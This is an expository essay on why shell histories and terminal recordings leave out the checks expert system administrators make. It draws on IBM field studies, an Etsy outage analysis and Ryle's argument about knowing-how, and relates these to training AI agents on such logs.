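# Tacit Knowledge and Unrecorded Checks in the Logged Work of Expert System Administrators

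## What a shell history and a session recording contain

System administrators keep an organisation's servers, databases and networks running. They do much of this work through a shell, a program that reads a line of text, runs it as a command and shows the result. On most Linux systems the shell is Bash. A shell history is the list of command lines that the shell saves as the user enters them. A session recording is a replayable capture of what a terminal displayed, often with timing and sometimes with keystrokes. Organisations have long kept both for convenience and audit. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model issues commands and reads the results, now also want them as teaching material.

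A skilled administrator does much of the job without typing. She relies partly on tacit knowledge, which shows in what a person does but which the person has not put, or cannot put, into words. She also relies on knowledge she could easily state if asked but has no reason to type. In both cases the log contains the command but not the reasons for it. How much is missing depends on the kind of log.

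### A constructed example

The following session is invented. An administrator logs in from her laptop to db03, a retired database server, and frees some disk space by deleting an old copy of the data:

```
ssh db03
cd /srv/postgres
rm -rf main.old
```

The last line removes the directory `main.old` and everything beneath it without confirmation, and the shell has no undo. To a reader without context, the session looks reckless because she did not first list the directory, check whether a program still had the files open, or make a backup.

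When she typed the three lines, she knew from memory that her team had replaced db03 in the spring. Before logging in, she had looked at a monitoring dashboard in her browser. It showed the new server replicating normally, which meant that a second, continuously updated copy of the live data existed. She had also asked a colleague in the team's chat whether anybody still needed the old copy, and he had said no. After typing the `rm` line but before pressing Enter, she reread the host name in the prompt to make sure she was on db03 and not its replacement. She also knew that someone had successfully restored the latest backup onto a spare machine the night before.

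The dashboard, the chat message and the second look at the prompt are invisible checks. An operator uses these to test whether a step is safe, and they leave no trace in the record being discussed. The replacement in the spring and the successful restore are unspoken context, meaning things the operator knows about the system, its users and its past that are missing from the record.

A hurried colleague who had checked nothing could have typed the same three lines and, with a little luck, got the same result. The example stipulates that the operator made checks, but a real log doesn't show whether unrecorded checks took place. A reader who finds no check in a log therefore cannot conclude that the operator made one mentally.

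The three lines are in two different history files. Bash on the laptop saved `ssh db03`, and Bash on the server saved the other two. Reconstructing the sequence requires merging the two files, which by default have no timestamps.

### What Bash saves, and what it drops

Bash keeps a history list in memory and a history file on disk. According to GNU's *Commands For History*, Bash adds a non-empty line to the list when the user presses Enter. The list therefore omits lines that the user abandoned with Ctrl-C and characters that she deleted before pressing Enter. When the shell exits, Bash copies the most recent entries to the file, which is `~/.bash_history` unless the user chooses another. The default limit is 500 entries, which may cover a few days on a busy machine.

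GNU's *Bash History Facilities* specifies that Bash saves the text of a line to the history list before replacing variables with their values. If she had typed `rm -rf "$OLD"`, the history would contain `$OLD`, and nobody could tell from that line alone which directory she had deleted. Bash does expand history shorthand before saving a line, so it records `!!`, which repeats the previous command, as the full command. It records aliases as typed. On some systems the administrator's `rm` is an alias for `rm -i`, which asks before each deletion, but the history shows only `rm`.

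Several settings remove more commands from the history, and checks are especially likely to be lost. GNU's *Bash Variables* describes three values of `HISTCONTROL` that do this. With `ignoredups`, Bash skips a line that matches the one before it, so an administrator who runs the same status command six times in a row while waiting for a server leaves one entry. With `erasedups`, Bash removes every earlier copy of a line before saving the new one. Suppose she runs `ls`, deletes a directory, then runs `ls` again to see the result. The history now shows the deletion followed by `ls`, with no record that she looked first. With `ignorespace`, Bash drops any line that begins with a space, which people commonly use to keep passwords out of the file. Debian and Ubuntu give new users a start-up file that turns on both `ignoredups` and `ignorespace`.

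The other variable, `HISTIGNORE`, holds patterns for lines that Bash should not save. A user who wants a tidy history might set it to `ls:pwd:hostname`, the commands an administrator uses to check where she is and what is there. A pattern must match the whole line, so this setting drops `ls` but keeps `ls -l`. With neither variable set, Bash saves every line its parser reads, but not what she types inside another program. If she had opened the database's client and counted the rows in a table before deleting anything, the history would show that she started the client but not the query she ran.

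Bash history can list commands out of order when several shells are open. Administrators commonly keep several terminals open on one machine, and each Bash process holds its own list of commands until it exits. Suppose an administrator keeps one shell open from nine to five and opens a second at ten for a five-minute check. If both shells append to the history file, the ten o'clock check appears before everything she did in the first shell from nine onwards. Appending requires the `histappend` option; without it, according to GNU, a closing shell overwrites the file. GoLinuxCloud's *Fix Bash History Not Saving All Commands in Linux*, a how-to guide, attributes missing commands both to this overwriting and to sessions that end abruptly.

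The usual remedy is to have each shell write its new lines to the history file, and read in the other shells' new lines, every time it prints a prompt. GNU's *Bash History Builtins* documents the two options for this, `history -a` and `history -n`. The resulting history is closer to the true order, but it mixes lines from different windows without labeling which window each came from. The `history` command can also clear the list, delete chosen entries, or add an entry by hand with `history -s`. A line in a history is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that someone ran the command there.

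A shell history doesn't include command output or exit status, the number by which a program reports success or failure, so mistyped commands that failed are listed alongside commands that worked, with nothing to mark the difference. Bash writes times to the file only if the user has set `HISTTIMEFORMAT`, and these show when a command was entered, not how long it ran. The working directory appears only indirectly, through lines such as `cd /srv/postgres`. If an early `cd` has dropped out of the file, every relative path after it becomes ambiguous, and a command such as `rm -rf main.old` could be harmless or disastrous depending on the directory.

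A pasted command and a typed one also look the same in a history, because Bash saves the finished line however it was entered. The difference matters because a command's source affects how well it has been checked. An administrator who pastes a line from a runbook, a written procedure that her colleagues have reviewed, relies on their checks as well as their syntax. One who pastes from a web forum relies on a stranger's guess about a different machine. Someone who types the line has composed it for the case at hand or remembers it from the last time.

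### Recordings of the terminal

A session recorder sits between the user's terminal and the shell and copies what passes between them. The oldest one in common use is `script`, which dates from an early version of Berkeley Unix. By default it logs only output, according to the manual page *script(1)*, but commands still appear in the log because the terminal normally echoes typed characters to the screen. `script` can also write timing data to a separate file. In the classic format, each entry gives the time since the last output and the number of characters that then appeared.

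The manual page for `script` lists as a bug that the program logs everything, including backspaces. This behavior is useful for studying what an operator nearly did. If she types `rm -rf main`, notices the missing `.old` and erases the line, the log keeps the characters and their erasure, while a Bash history would have no record of either. An erased or interrupted command is one kind of abstention, meaning a command that the operator considered, or could have run, but did not run. Recorders can capture an abstention only if the operator typed at least part of the command.

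Keystroke logging is optional in `script` and risky because it stores passwords, which the terminal does not echo and an output log therefore misses. Asciinema, a newer recorder, also leaves out keyboard input by default, for the same reason according to the Linux news site LWN.

asciinema writes a text file in which every event has an interval in seconds, a code and some data. asciinema's *asciicast v3*, the specification of the format, provides codes for output, input, a change of window size, a marker and the exit of the session. In a recording of the constructed session, the moment before the deletion might look like this:

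```
[4.210, "o", "\r\n"]
```

The terminal moved to a new line 4.21 seconds after the previous event because she waited that long before pressing Enter. In the example she was rereading the host name, but the recording would contain the same event if she had been answering a question from the next desk. The file keeps the full interval even when asciinema's idle-time limit is set. According to asciinema's manual, the recorder only writes the limit into the file's header, and the player shortens long pauses during playback. A person who watches with a limit of two seconds sees a two-second pause, while a program that reads the file directly gets the full 4.21. Pressing Ctrl-\, by contrast, suspends capture until the user presses it again.

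Timing can help identify pasted commands, because pasted text reaches the screen in a burst rather than a character or two at a time. But a line that the user recalls with the up-arrow key also appears all at once, so you cannot tell recall from pasting in an output-only recording. If the recording also captures keystrokes, recall shows as a single arrow key.

Both recorders can store one exit status for the whole session, but neither records whether individual commands succeeded, so a reader has to infer failure from error messages. A successful `rm` prints nothing. A recording of the three lines would therefore add to the history only a login banner, the prompts with the host name, the timing, and the lack of output after the deletion.

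Organisations that record for audit tend to use other tools. `sudo` lets a permitted user run a command with administrator rights, and its ordinary log records the user and the command line. An organisation that also wants the input and output has to turn on that logging, as Simplified Guide, a how-to site, shows. Each session then gets its own directory, which a manual page from Sudo (2013) says contains separate files for terminal input, terminal output and timing. Three more files hold the command's standard streams, and these stay empty unless `sudo` ran as part of a pipeline. The recording covers only the privileged command, so it omits anything the administrator looked at beforehand under her ordinary account.

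`tlog` covers the whole login. It runs in place of the user's shell, starts the real shell and, according to its manual page, "logs whatever passes between" the shell and the terminal. By default it logs output but not user input, though this can be configured. SSSD, a Linux service that handles user logins, can start `tlog` for chosen users. According to SSSD's manual page, the feature works only with text terminals, so it doesn't record what happens in a browser window.

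### Programs as the kernel logs them

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own audit facility. If an administrator adds a rule for it, the kernel logs each execution of a program with the time, the arguments, the working directory and the account the user first logged in with. Because the facility works below the shell, it records arguments after the shell has filled in variables and wildcards, so the audit log has the real directory name where the history has `$OLD`. Clearing the Bash history does not affect the audit log. The log also includes programs that scripts and scheduled jobs start, and a reader has to separate those from the operator's own commands.

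The audit log omits `cd` because the shell carries it out internally, without starting a program. The log on db03 would show the constructed session's `rm` and its working directory, among dozens of small programs that the login started. It would not include terminal output. Its success field shows only whether a program started, so a deletion that failed halfway looks the same as one that finished.

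The table sets these records side by side, each with the options that people commonly turn on.

| Record | Commands | Output | Timing | Deleted or interrupted typing | Working directory | Other windows | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bash history | Lines as entered, variables unexpanded | No | Only with `HISTTIMEFORMAT` | No | Only through `cd` lines | The user's other Bash shells on that machine, unlabelled | No |
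| `script` | As echoed on screen | Yes | Optional file | Yes, if echoed | If the prompt shows it | No | No |
| asciinema | As echoed on screen | Yes | Yes, in its own format | Yes, if echoed | If the prompt shows it | No | Separate audio stream, live broadcasts only |
| `sudo`, ordinary log | The privileged command | No | Time of the command | No | At the start | No | No |
| `sudo`, session log | The privileged command and what the user types inside it | Yes | Yes | Only inside the command | At the start | No | No |
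| `tlog` | As echoed on screen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if echoed | If the prompt shows it | No | No |
| Kernel audit log | Programs with expanded arguments | No | Start of each program | No | Yes | Programs from any terminal on that machine | No |

The last two columns are nearly empty, and most of the constructed example falls under them. The nearest exception for speech is asciinema, which lets a user add audio commentary while broadcasting a session live through a server. Its file format, however, has no event for sound.

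Suppose db03 had run all of these recorders at once, including keystroke logging. The combined record would include the host name in the prompt, the four-second wait, the full path and the exact time of the deletion. It would still lack her glance at the prompt, because a recorder captures what the screen displayed, not what she read. The dashboard would be in her browser, outside this record. Her question would be in the chat archive, and the restore test would be in logs on the spare machine, under someone else's name. An old ticket might match her memory of the replacement, or there might be no record of it. Other records can therefore show some of the checks that this one lacks, and someone who knows where to look could recover some of the missing grounds if the systems' clocks agree.

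### Why people who train agents want these records

A demonstration is a record of someone doing a task, used to train a model to do it. Supervised fine-tuning further trains a language model to reproduce given examples by adjusting its numerical weights so that each piece of text in the examples becomes more probable, given the text before it. Behaviour cloning, an older idea from robotics and control, means learning to act by predicting the expert's next action from what the record shows before it. The resulting model is called the clone. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to behaviour cloning when the examples consist of commands and their output, and training scores the model on the commands. If the constructed session were used as a demonstration, the clone would get `ssh db03` and `cd /srv/postgres` as input and `rm -rf main.old` as the right answer.

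Shell histories and session recordings are appealing because administrators produce them during their normal work. The tasks are real, and nobody has to pay an expert to demonstrate them. The records are also already text, in the same form that an agent reads and writes. A session recording includes the machine's response to each command as well as the command.

There are also large public collections of recordings. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, cut recordings from asciinema's public site into 823,989 short clips, totaling about 1,100 hours. They used the clips to train a model that generates video of a terminal rather than an agent that operates one. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, collected 80,870 recordings from the same site to build test tasks for agents. They value the recordings as authentic work, with commands and system responses in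 order, but report that the recordings lack any explicit statement of the developer's goal and omit the state of the underlying machine. To build the tasks, they had a language model infer the goal from the transcript and an agent rebuild a plausible machine by trial and error.

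## Checks that administrators make outside the terminal

A language model can guess from a terminal transcript what an administrator was trying to do. It is harder to guess how she knew that each step was safe, because she may have tested it somewhere that the transcript doesn't cover. Which checks are missing depends on the type of record. For example, if she runs a command from inside a text editor, Bash doesn't save it in its history, but a session recording captures both the command and its output.

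Invisible checks can be sorted by where they happen. In the constructed session on db03, the administrator made one check in perception when she looked at the prompt a second time, one in conversation when she asked a colleague a question, and one in another window when she looked at the dashboard. Administrators can also make checks before a session starts, by rehearsing a change or making a backup. Restoring the backup on the spare machine would have been such a check if she had done it herself, but somebody else did it, so it was part of the context for her work.

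Habits and abstentions fit the definition less well. A habit is a protective way of working that an operator follows without thinking about it, so it guards against an error without testing for it. An abstention is usually the result of a check rather than a check. Both belong in the classification because they prevent the same accidents and leave just as little in a log.

### The IBM field studies

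The most direct evidence about such checks comes from researchers who filmed administrators at work. Starting in 2002, a group at IBM's Almaden Research Center watched people run databases, websites, storage and computer security in companies and universities. Haber and Bailey (2007), in *Design Guidelines for System Administration Tools Developed through Ethnographic Field Studies*, report 16 visits to six sites over four years. Kandogan, Maglio and colleagues (2009), in *Scripting Practices in Complex Systems Management*, describe the method in more detail. Two researchers carried out each observation over three to five days. One followed an administrator and filmed the screen and the office, while the other took notes and occasionally asked questions. They asked administrators to talk aloud as they worked, as far as the work allowed, and asked them about anything unclear at the end of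 the day. In all, the researchers observed and interviewed more than 30 people.

Filming was important because, according to Haber and Bailey, administrators' own accounts of their work did not always match the tapes. It also kept the sample small, and all of the sample came from large organisations. The group also wanted to know what made the work so expensive and what better tools would look like. It did not count checks, so the studies describe episodes well but do not show how often administrators check anything. The names are pseudonyms, and Haber and Bailey combined some personal details across people, so "Christine" in one paper may differ in some respects from "Christine" in another.

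### In the head and in conversation

In autumn 2002 the researchers filmed Christine, a database administrator, rehearsing an operation for an important customer. She had to move some very large tables out of a storage area that was nearly full. Mike, who had looked after this customer before her, sat next to her. She typed the command to start her first script, then read it over for a couple of minutes without pressing Enter. Mike suggested running the script in the background, so she added an `&` at the end. After another minute or so, she pressed Enter.

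A Bash history would record all of this as one line. A session recording with timing would also show a gap of a few minutes and that the `&` was typed late, but it would not show Mike's involvement.

The command failed immediately because the script that shut down SAP, the customer's business software, had also stopped the underlying database. Christine had not known that it would. Two people had read the command carefully, but they missed the problem because they checked the text of the command and not the state of the machine.

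Mike later made a check that would be hard to capture even in a complete recording. While following the output of Christine's scripts, he realised that he had not seen the error the database normally printed when an administrator altered a table's primary key, the column or columns that identify each row. He concluded that they had skipped a step and wrote a short script to perform it. When Christine ran the script, she sent him the code of the message she got, and he replied that it was "a good message". A recording would contain all the output he had read, but nothing in it would show when he noticed that the error was missing.

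Administrators often checked their work by talking with a colleague. Haber and Bailey describe Christine and a more experienced colleague working side by side through critical operations. Before running a command that could damage the system if they got it wrong, they asked each other "are you sure?" several times and went ahead only when both were satisfied, although the log of such a session has only one user name on it.

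George, who managed web servers, is the clearest example of how much of an administrator's work can happen in conversation. One Friday he had a few minutes of work left on a new server when an uninformative error message stopped him. *Collaboration in System Administration*, another article from the IBM project, divides the two and a half hours of troubleshooting into 30-second slices and classifies what he did in each. He was dealing with other people, by phone, instant message, email or face to face, in 91% of the slices, and interacting with the system in 6%. A command log could have captured only that 6%, about nine minutes. This was one session, and the researchers call its level of collaboration extreme, so the 91% can't be taken as the norm for the profession. However, they also report seeing people solve problems together much more often than alone.

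Not all of that talk was checking. Of the total, 21% concerned the collaboration itself, such as who should call whom. For most of the session the talk did not work as a check, because a second opinion is worth much less when it rests entirely on what the first person says he saw. George was the only person with direct access to the failing system. An application architect on the phone and a support technician on instant messaging told him what to look at, and he typed the commands and reported the results. But he had misunderstood which way one network connection ran, misread a network trace accordingly, and passed the misreading on. His colleague Ted found the fault after going back to his own office and looking at the configuration himself.

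George's command history would also mislead a reader who took it as a sample of his judgment. Some of the commands under his name came from the architect, for whom George was typing and reporting what he saw.

### Before the session and in other windows

Christine and Mike could safely make so many errors in the table move because they were not yet working on the production system. Their organisation required database administrators to try each change on a series of test machines, each more like the production system than the last. Haber and Bailey write that Christine might spend up to a week writing scripts and practising a single change. She worked from twenty pages of instructions by Hillary, a colleague who had done the job before, and from a one-page plan that began with a five-hour backup. She split the work into seven scripts so that she could check the output after each one and back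 out early.

Once the scripts worked on the last test machine, Christine expected to change only the server name and run them on the production machine. The production log would then show a long and dangerous operation with almost no mistakes or hesitation. Her wrong turns and most of the checking would be in the test machines' logs, so anyone who collected only the production log would miss them.

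Web administrators also prepared, though they rehearsed less strictly. Bill deployed web applications, the largest of which took 300 to 400 steps. Before a deployment, he carefully wrote the commands he would need in a text file, then copied them into the terminal one after another during the hours set aside for the change. His shell history for those hours would show correct commands at short intervals, but a careless administrator who remembered the commands well might leave the same history.

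Administrators make other checks during the session, but elsewhere on the screen. Mike had Christine open a second terminal to follow her script's output as it appeared. In one step of her plan, an administrator tested access to a moved table by listing its contents on an SAP screen, without using the shell. She also monitored the databases with web tools, as did many of the administrators in the studies, some of whom had built their own.

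Most looks at a monitoring screen find nothing wrong, and the operator carries on. A record of commands is especially poor at preserving these checks because a reassuring result does not lead to a new command. Research on control rooms suggests that such checks can involve considerable skill. In *There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye*, Mumaw and colleagues (2000) studied operators at two nuclear plants during normal running, when there is no emergency to direct their attention. Although the plants had different control-room interfaces, the study found strong consistencies in what made monitoring difficult and in the strategies operators had developed to make it easier. These strategies suggest that the operators were doing more than waiting for something to happen. Roth, in *Finishing the Interface Design*, a talk about this line of fieldwork, describes the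 common assumption that normal running is placid and that monitoring it requires only such vigilant waiting.

The comparison with administrators is limited because monitoring is a plant operator's main task, while an administrator does it between other jobs. It still shows that an expert can spend hours checking without adding an entry to a log of her actions.

### Habits and abstentions

One of the databases Christine managed had 25,000 tables with eight-letter names, many of them nearly alike. She never typed a table name but pasted it from the task instructions. Kandogan and colleagues saw her do the same with script names, which she copied from a fresh directory listing. Copying prevents typing errors, and copying from a listing also confirms that the file is there, because she cannot copy a name that does not appear. The log does not show this check, since the saved command is the same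 as if she had typed it from memory.

Some habits do leave a mark in the command, but only an informed reader would recognise it. During the rehearsal, a missing semicolon stopped one of Christine's scripts from connecting to the right database server. The program reported the error but kept going, and for more than half an hour it built a table in the wrong place while she could do nothing. When she ran the script again, she added the option `-s`, which makes the program stop at the first error. She then changed `-tvf` to `-stvf` throughout the written instructions. Anyone who later pasted the command from those instructions would get the protection, whether or not they knew about the delay that prompted it, and the log would show only an extra letter.

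She also had a habit of scheduling risky commands a minute or more ahead instead of running them directly, which left her time to change her mind. While the table move was running, people on a conference call asked her to back up a customer's database twice, once that day with the database running and once on Saturday with it shut down. She opened the file that lists scheduled jobs, reactivated an existing backup line and set it for 16:00, about a minute away. She ran `date` from inside the editor a few times to check the time. Then she typed the command to save the file, waited about three seconds, and pressed Enter.

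Seconds later she realised she had picked the wrong line. In about a minute the system would shut down a live database in the middle of the working day. She changed the file back, fumbling several commands in her hurry, and looked for the backup in the list of running processes. At Mike's suggestion she also checked the date on its log file, and confirmed that the backup had not started.

The researchers filmed the administrator making checks. The identifiable ones concerned the time, but her mistake was choosing the wrong job. The built-in delay saved her, and she told the researchers that she usually allowed more than a minute for this reason. A Bash history of the episode would show two edits of the schedule and then a burst of process listings, so it would record her recovery far better than her precautions. It would omit her calls to `date` because she ran them inside the editor.

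Decisions not to act leave even less evidence in a log. A security administrator at a university told the IBM researchers, "I'll never type my password on a Windows box," because he could not tell whether the machine was secure. A log has no entry for a password he did not type, so a reader could not tell whether he had refused to type it or had simply not been near a Windows machine that week.

In another case at the same university, an administrator's reason for not acting was recorded only by luck. In a meeting about hacking tools, one of the visiting researchers searched the web for a program called ettercap. Within minutes, an administrator working elsewhere had spotted the traffic, identified the machine, gone through the mail logs and probed one of the machine's ports. He thought it looked like research, but he asked in the administrators' shared chat whether anybody knew who it was.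 A colleague in the meeting explained, and he dropped the matter. A record of his commands would show that the investigation stopped but not why, because the reason was in one line of the chat.

### What administrators do not know about their systems

All of these checks depend on knowing what could go wrong, and administrators often know less about their systems than outsiders assume. In *A Survey of System Administrator Mental Models and Situation Awareness*, Hrebec and Stiber (2001) asked administrators how complete their mental picture of their own system was, and the average answer was 77%. The administrators attributed about 71% of what they did not know to software and the rest to hardware. They credited nearly half of what they did know to hands-on experience, another quarter to their own reading, and only about 13% to formal education and training combined.

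These numbers are weak evidence, because Hrebec and Stiber posted the survey to twelve internet newsgroups in May 2000 and received only 54 replies, from people who chose to answer. They say the results do not generalise to any defined population. The question is also odd, because a person who rates her own understanding at 77% has to estimate how much she doesn't know. George, for example, would presumably have counted the direction of that network connection among the things he knew.

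Still, the finding points in the same direction as the IBM group's observations, and it remains current. Haber and Bailey observed that each specialist looked after one component, which can leave nobody who fully understands the whole system. Surfing Complexity's *dear researchers* (2026), a practitioner's note on why incidents are hard to handle, makes the same point about current software, in which different teams own the many small services in a system.

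When Hrebec and Stiber asked administrators what they did if they did not know how to fix something, the most common answers were to search online (43% of the time) and to experiment and see what works (37%). A deliberate experiment on a harmless machine and a blind guess on an important one can appear as the same line in a command history. Some checks are also missing because the administrator did not know there was anything to check. Christine did not ask whether the database was running before her first script because she did not know that stopping SAP would stop it.

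### An outage pieced together from several records

Researchers can find checks that a command log lacks without having an observer film the work. Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, reconstructed one after the event. On 4 December 2014, in the holiday shopping season, the personalised homepage of the online marketplace Etsy began to fail and fell back to a generic list of popular items. Eight engineers worked on the problem. *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), an online summary of the thesis, lists what Allspaw collected: transcripts of several chat channels, logs of which dashboards and graphs the engineers opened, the times of code changes, and the alerts that had fired. He then interviewed the engineers using cued recall, in which reminders of an event help people remember what they were thinking.

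The cause was obscure. An article on the company's blog linked to a shop that had closed. Requests for that shop's data returned errors, which the system did not cache as it did ordinary results, so every visit to the homepage triggered the slow request again. The first reports came at 1:06 p.m., and half an hour later the engineers had traced the fault to the blog post. They discussed five hypotheses along the way. Each time someone proposed one, they looked for evidence to confirm or refute it, and after each corrective action they watched to see whether it had worked. A list of the commands and code changes from that hour would leave out most of the searching the engineers did between actions.

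On two occasions in Allspaw's thesis, the engineers pushed changes through without waiting for the automated tests to finish. Judging by the chat, they seem to have been using a different check, since they decided on most changes to the live site by agreeing on them with colleagues. Allspaw lists this preference for peer review over automated tests among the four rules of thumb that the engineers followed. Someone who saw only the deployment record might think the team was cutting corners under pressure.

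He does not show that the substitute was as good as the tests, and could not have done so from one outage. But the case shows that the checks made in another window and in conversation left traces in the dashboard logs and the chat, and that someone who gathered those records in time could match them to the actions.

### Whether the check took place

Command logs make the administrators on IBM's tapes look less careful than they were, but the evidence is weaker for administrators in general. The researchers watched large organisations in which downtime was expensive, and the most detailed episodes come from database administrators, who according to Haber and Bailey rehearsed more strictly than their colleagues in web and storage. The administrators were also being filmed while a researcher asked them to explain themselves, which might make anyone more careful.

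The absence of a recorded check may also mean that no check was made. Christine once stopped the wrong database process. Each entry in the process list on her screen wrapped over several lines, and she took the identifying number from the wrong entry. Haber and Bailey fairly criticise the tool, but they do not say whether she compared the number with the process name before using it. In a shell history, her command would look exactly like a correct one. A reader who has learned that experts check in their heads would be inclined to assume that she checked too, but she either did not check or checked and missed the error.

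A little arithmetic makes the problem more exact. Suppose that, before looking at any record, a reader thinks the operator checked with probability *p*. Suppose also that a check of this kind, if it took place, would leave a trace in the available records with probability *t*, and that no trace appears when there was no check. If the reader looks and finds nothing, the probability that the operator checked becomes

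*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)]

If *p*, the probability that the operator made a check, is 0.8 and the check is rereading a line before pressing Enter, then *t*, the probability that the check leaves a trace in the shell history, is zero. Finding no trace leaves the probability that the operator checked at 0.8, so the reader's belief about the operator's care still rests on her assumptions. For a check that would leave a trace nine times out of ten, finding none lowers the probability to about 0.29. A missing trace can therefore be good evidence that nobody checked, but only where a check would normally have left one. These numbers are made up, and in practice *p* is hard to estimate because none of these studies measured it.

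The useful question is therefore where else a check would have left a trace. The answer differs from one kind to the next.

| Where the check happens | What could confirm it | What it means if that evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Thought or perception | A video, or a remark at the time; a pause in a recording is compatible with it | Nothing |
| Conversation | Chat archive, email, a recorded call | Little, because the two may have spoken in person |
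| Earlier in time | Logs of the test machine, backup records | A good deal, if those logs are complete |
| Another window | Records of who opened which dashboard | A good deal, unless the dashboard was on a shared screen |
| Habit of entry | Keystrokes or timing, which can separate typing from pasting | Slow, character-by-character typing counts against pasting |
| Abstention | A ticket or chat message that mentions the rejected step | Little |

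Results are weaker evidence of care than they seem. A good outcome may be luck, as it could have been on db03, and the two backup lines show that a bad outcome does not prove carelessness. Asking the operator afterwards helps, particularly if she has the records in front of her, but the IBM tapes show the risk of relying on memory alone.

People occasionally record that a check did not happen. *Moving Faster by Not Breaking Things*, by Sheehy and Reed, begins with a software change that was described by its author as "Minor change, no review needed" and triggered a major outage shortly after it went live. This note shows only that the change's author did not want a colleague to review it. The author may have tested it privately and missed the fault.

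The age of all this evidence matters, but it should not be given too much weight. The newsgroup survey dates from 2000, the filming of Christine from 2002, and the Etsy outage from 2014. In *Designing Tools for System Administrators*, Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova (2008) surveyed 125 administrators about the tools they used most. Only four of the many qualities covered had a statistically significant effect on how the administrators rated a tool or its information, and one of the four was whether the tool let them verify the results of their actions. Velasquez et al. remark that a log of past actions may be fairly easy to get, while a list of their outcomes is harder to produce. The survey shows that administrators value being able to check their results, but not how often they do so.

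More recent research looks at how administrators work with other people. For *The Secret Lives of SREs* (2020), Maguire spent three years studying teams that respond to outages. She notes that engineers who describe how they solved an outage tend to list the dashboards they opened and the machines they restarted, which explains little about how they knew what to do. *Why System Administration Is More Than Just Technology*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, describes interviews and focus groups that Mannat Kaur and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023. They found that negotiating with colleagues and users is central to the job and that organisations often do not count it as real work. Both lines of research support the older view that the job depends largely on conversation. Neither was designed to measure how often administrators check before running a dangerous command.

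Such a measurement would be possible without knowing what administrators were thinking. It would cover many occasions when administrators were about to delete an old copy of a database, including some when the dashboard showed that the new server had stopped replicating. Administrators who check the dashboard first should delete much less often when it shows this failure than when it does not, while those who don't check should delete at the same rate either way. The comparison would not show with certainty whether an administrator checked before any single deletion. It would also need a record of the times someone was about to delete but did not, which a command log does not keep.

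## Knowledge that its holder cannot put into words

Christine, the database administrator in the IBM films, could tell the researchers in a sentence why she scheduled risky commands ahead of time. Several philosophers have argued that skill also includes knowledge its holder cannot explain, however carefully they are questioned. If they are right, interviewing the person who made a log may not be enough to complete it.

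### Ryle's regress

The modern debate goes back to a lecture that the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave in November 1945. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that an action is intelligent only if the person first considers some truth or rule and then applies it. He called the defenders of this view intellectualists. They treat knowing how to do something, such as retiring a server without losing data, as a matter of knowing that certain things are true. Ryle's main argument against them runs as follows, with the deletion on db03 in place of his own examples:

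1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of considering a rule comes before it.
2. The administrator deletes `main.old` intelligently. She must therefore have considered a rule first, perhaps "delete old data only when the live data exists elsewhere".
3. Considering a rule is also something that people do well or badly. She might have thought of a rule about disk quotas instead, or of the right rule an hour too late.
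4. So, by step 1, she had to consider a further rule, about which rules to consider, before she could intelligently consider the rule about old data.
5. The further rule needs another before it, and so on without end. She could never start.

Ryle rejects step 1 because people do act intelligently. He remarks that if nobody had any money, nobody could borrow any. He also argues that the gap between thinking of a rule and carrying it out leads to a regress. Whatever bridges that gap must both understand the rule and set the hands moving, so it contains the same gap.

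His chess example illustrates the point without the logical argument. A clever player could tell a stupid one every maxim she knows. The stupid player could learn them all by heart and still play stupidly, because he would not see which maxim fitted the position or how to apply it. Similarly, a newcomer to system administration can follow a runbook to the letter on the wrong machine.

Ryle argued that intelligence is a manner of acting, and that a job done well need not contain more moves than the same job done badly. This complicates the search for invisible checks. A check is an extra act, such as a second look at the prompt, but some of an administrator's care may involve no extra act. A careful administrator and a careless colleague might each read the same prompt once and type the same line, but if the prompt had named the wrong host, only the careful one would have stopped. A reader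 who assumes that every careful deletion had a hidden check behind it will therefore sometimes infer one that never happened.

Ryle wrote that one can always state, in principle if not in practice, why a skilled person tends to succeed. People who know how to fish or cook have extracted principles from what they do and put them in books. Near the end of the lecture, though, he says that experts in such disciplines "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. The two remarks are compatible if stating a principle is a separate skill from acting on it. Ryle says this about giving advice, which he thought takes an ability to abstract, to express and to impress, and a good administrator may lack all three. He also called the extracted rules "banisters for toddlers", and thought they were useful mainly to people still learning.

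### The reply that knowing how is a kind of knowing that

Most philosophers accepted Ryle's distinction for half a century. But Carl Ginet identified a weak point in Ryle's regress argument in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*. A person leaving a room turns the knob and pushes the door because she knows that this opens it, but she need not say or think that sentence. If people can act on a fact without first contemplating it, the regress does not start, and intellectualists can still claim that know-how is knowledge of facts.

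Defenders of Ryle have tried to revive his regress argument. Brian Weatherson points out that using the right piece of knowledge at the right moment can itself be intelligent, even when it is not deliberate. Intellectualists answer that such a performance may be evidence of know-how without being guided by further know-how. The dispute is unresolved, but Ginet's observation about the door holds either way. The administrator can act on the fact that db03 is retired without rehearsing it, so if anybody could record her inner speech, the recording might not contain the fact either.

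Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, went further and argued that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu, 2025) describes their view as saying that a person knows how to do something if she knows, of some way relevant in the context, that it is a way for her to do it.

This requirement seems too easy to meet. Suppose a swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." If the pupil believes her, he knows that this is a way for him to swim, but he still cannot swim. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that he must know the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which means grasping it as someone who can use it does. Watching from the poolside does not give him that grasp.

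Critics have found this condition obscure, and some suspect that it presupposes the know-how it was supposed to explain. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that the two philosophers "give us no reason to take that proposal seriously". Stanley (2011), in *Know How*, blamed the resistance on the mistaken idea that people only contemplate facts, when they can also act on them directly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carlotta Pavese has offered the most concrete account of the condition. She compares a practical way of thinking about a task to a computer program, which breaks the task into the smallest operations that the system can already execute. A colleague who cannot perform each part of "Promote the standby database" may learn a fact about databases from it but cannot use it as an instruction.

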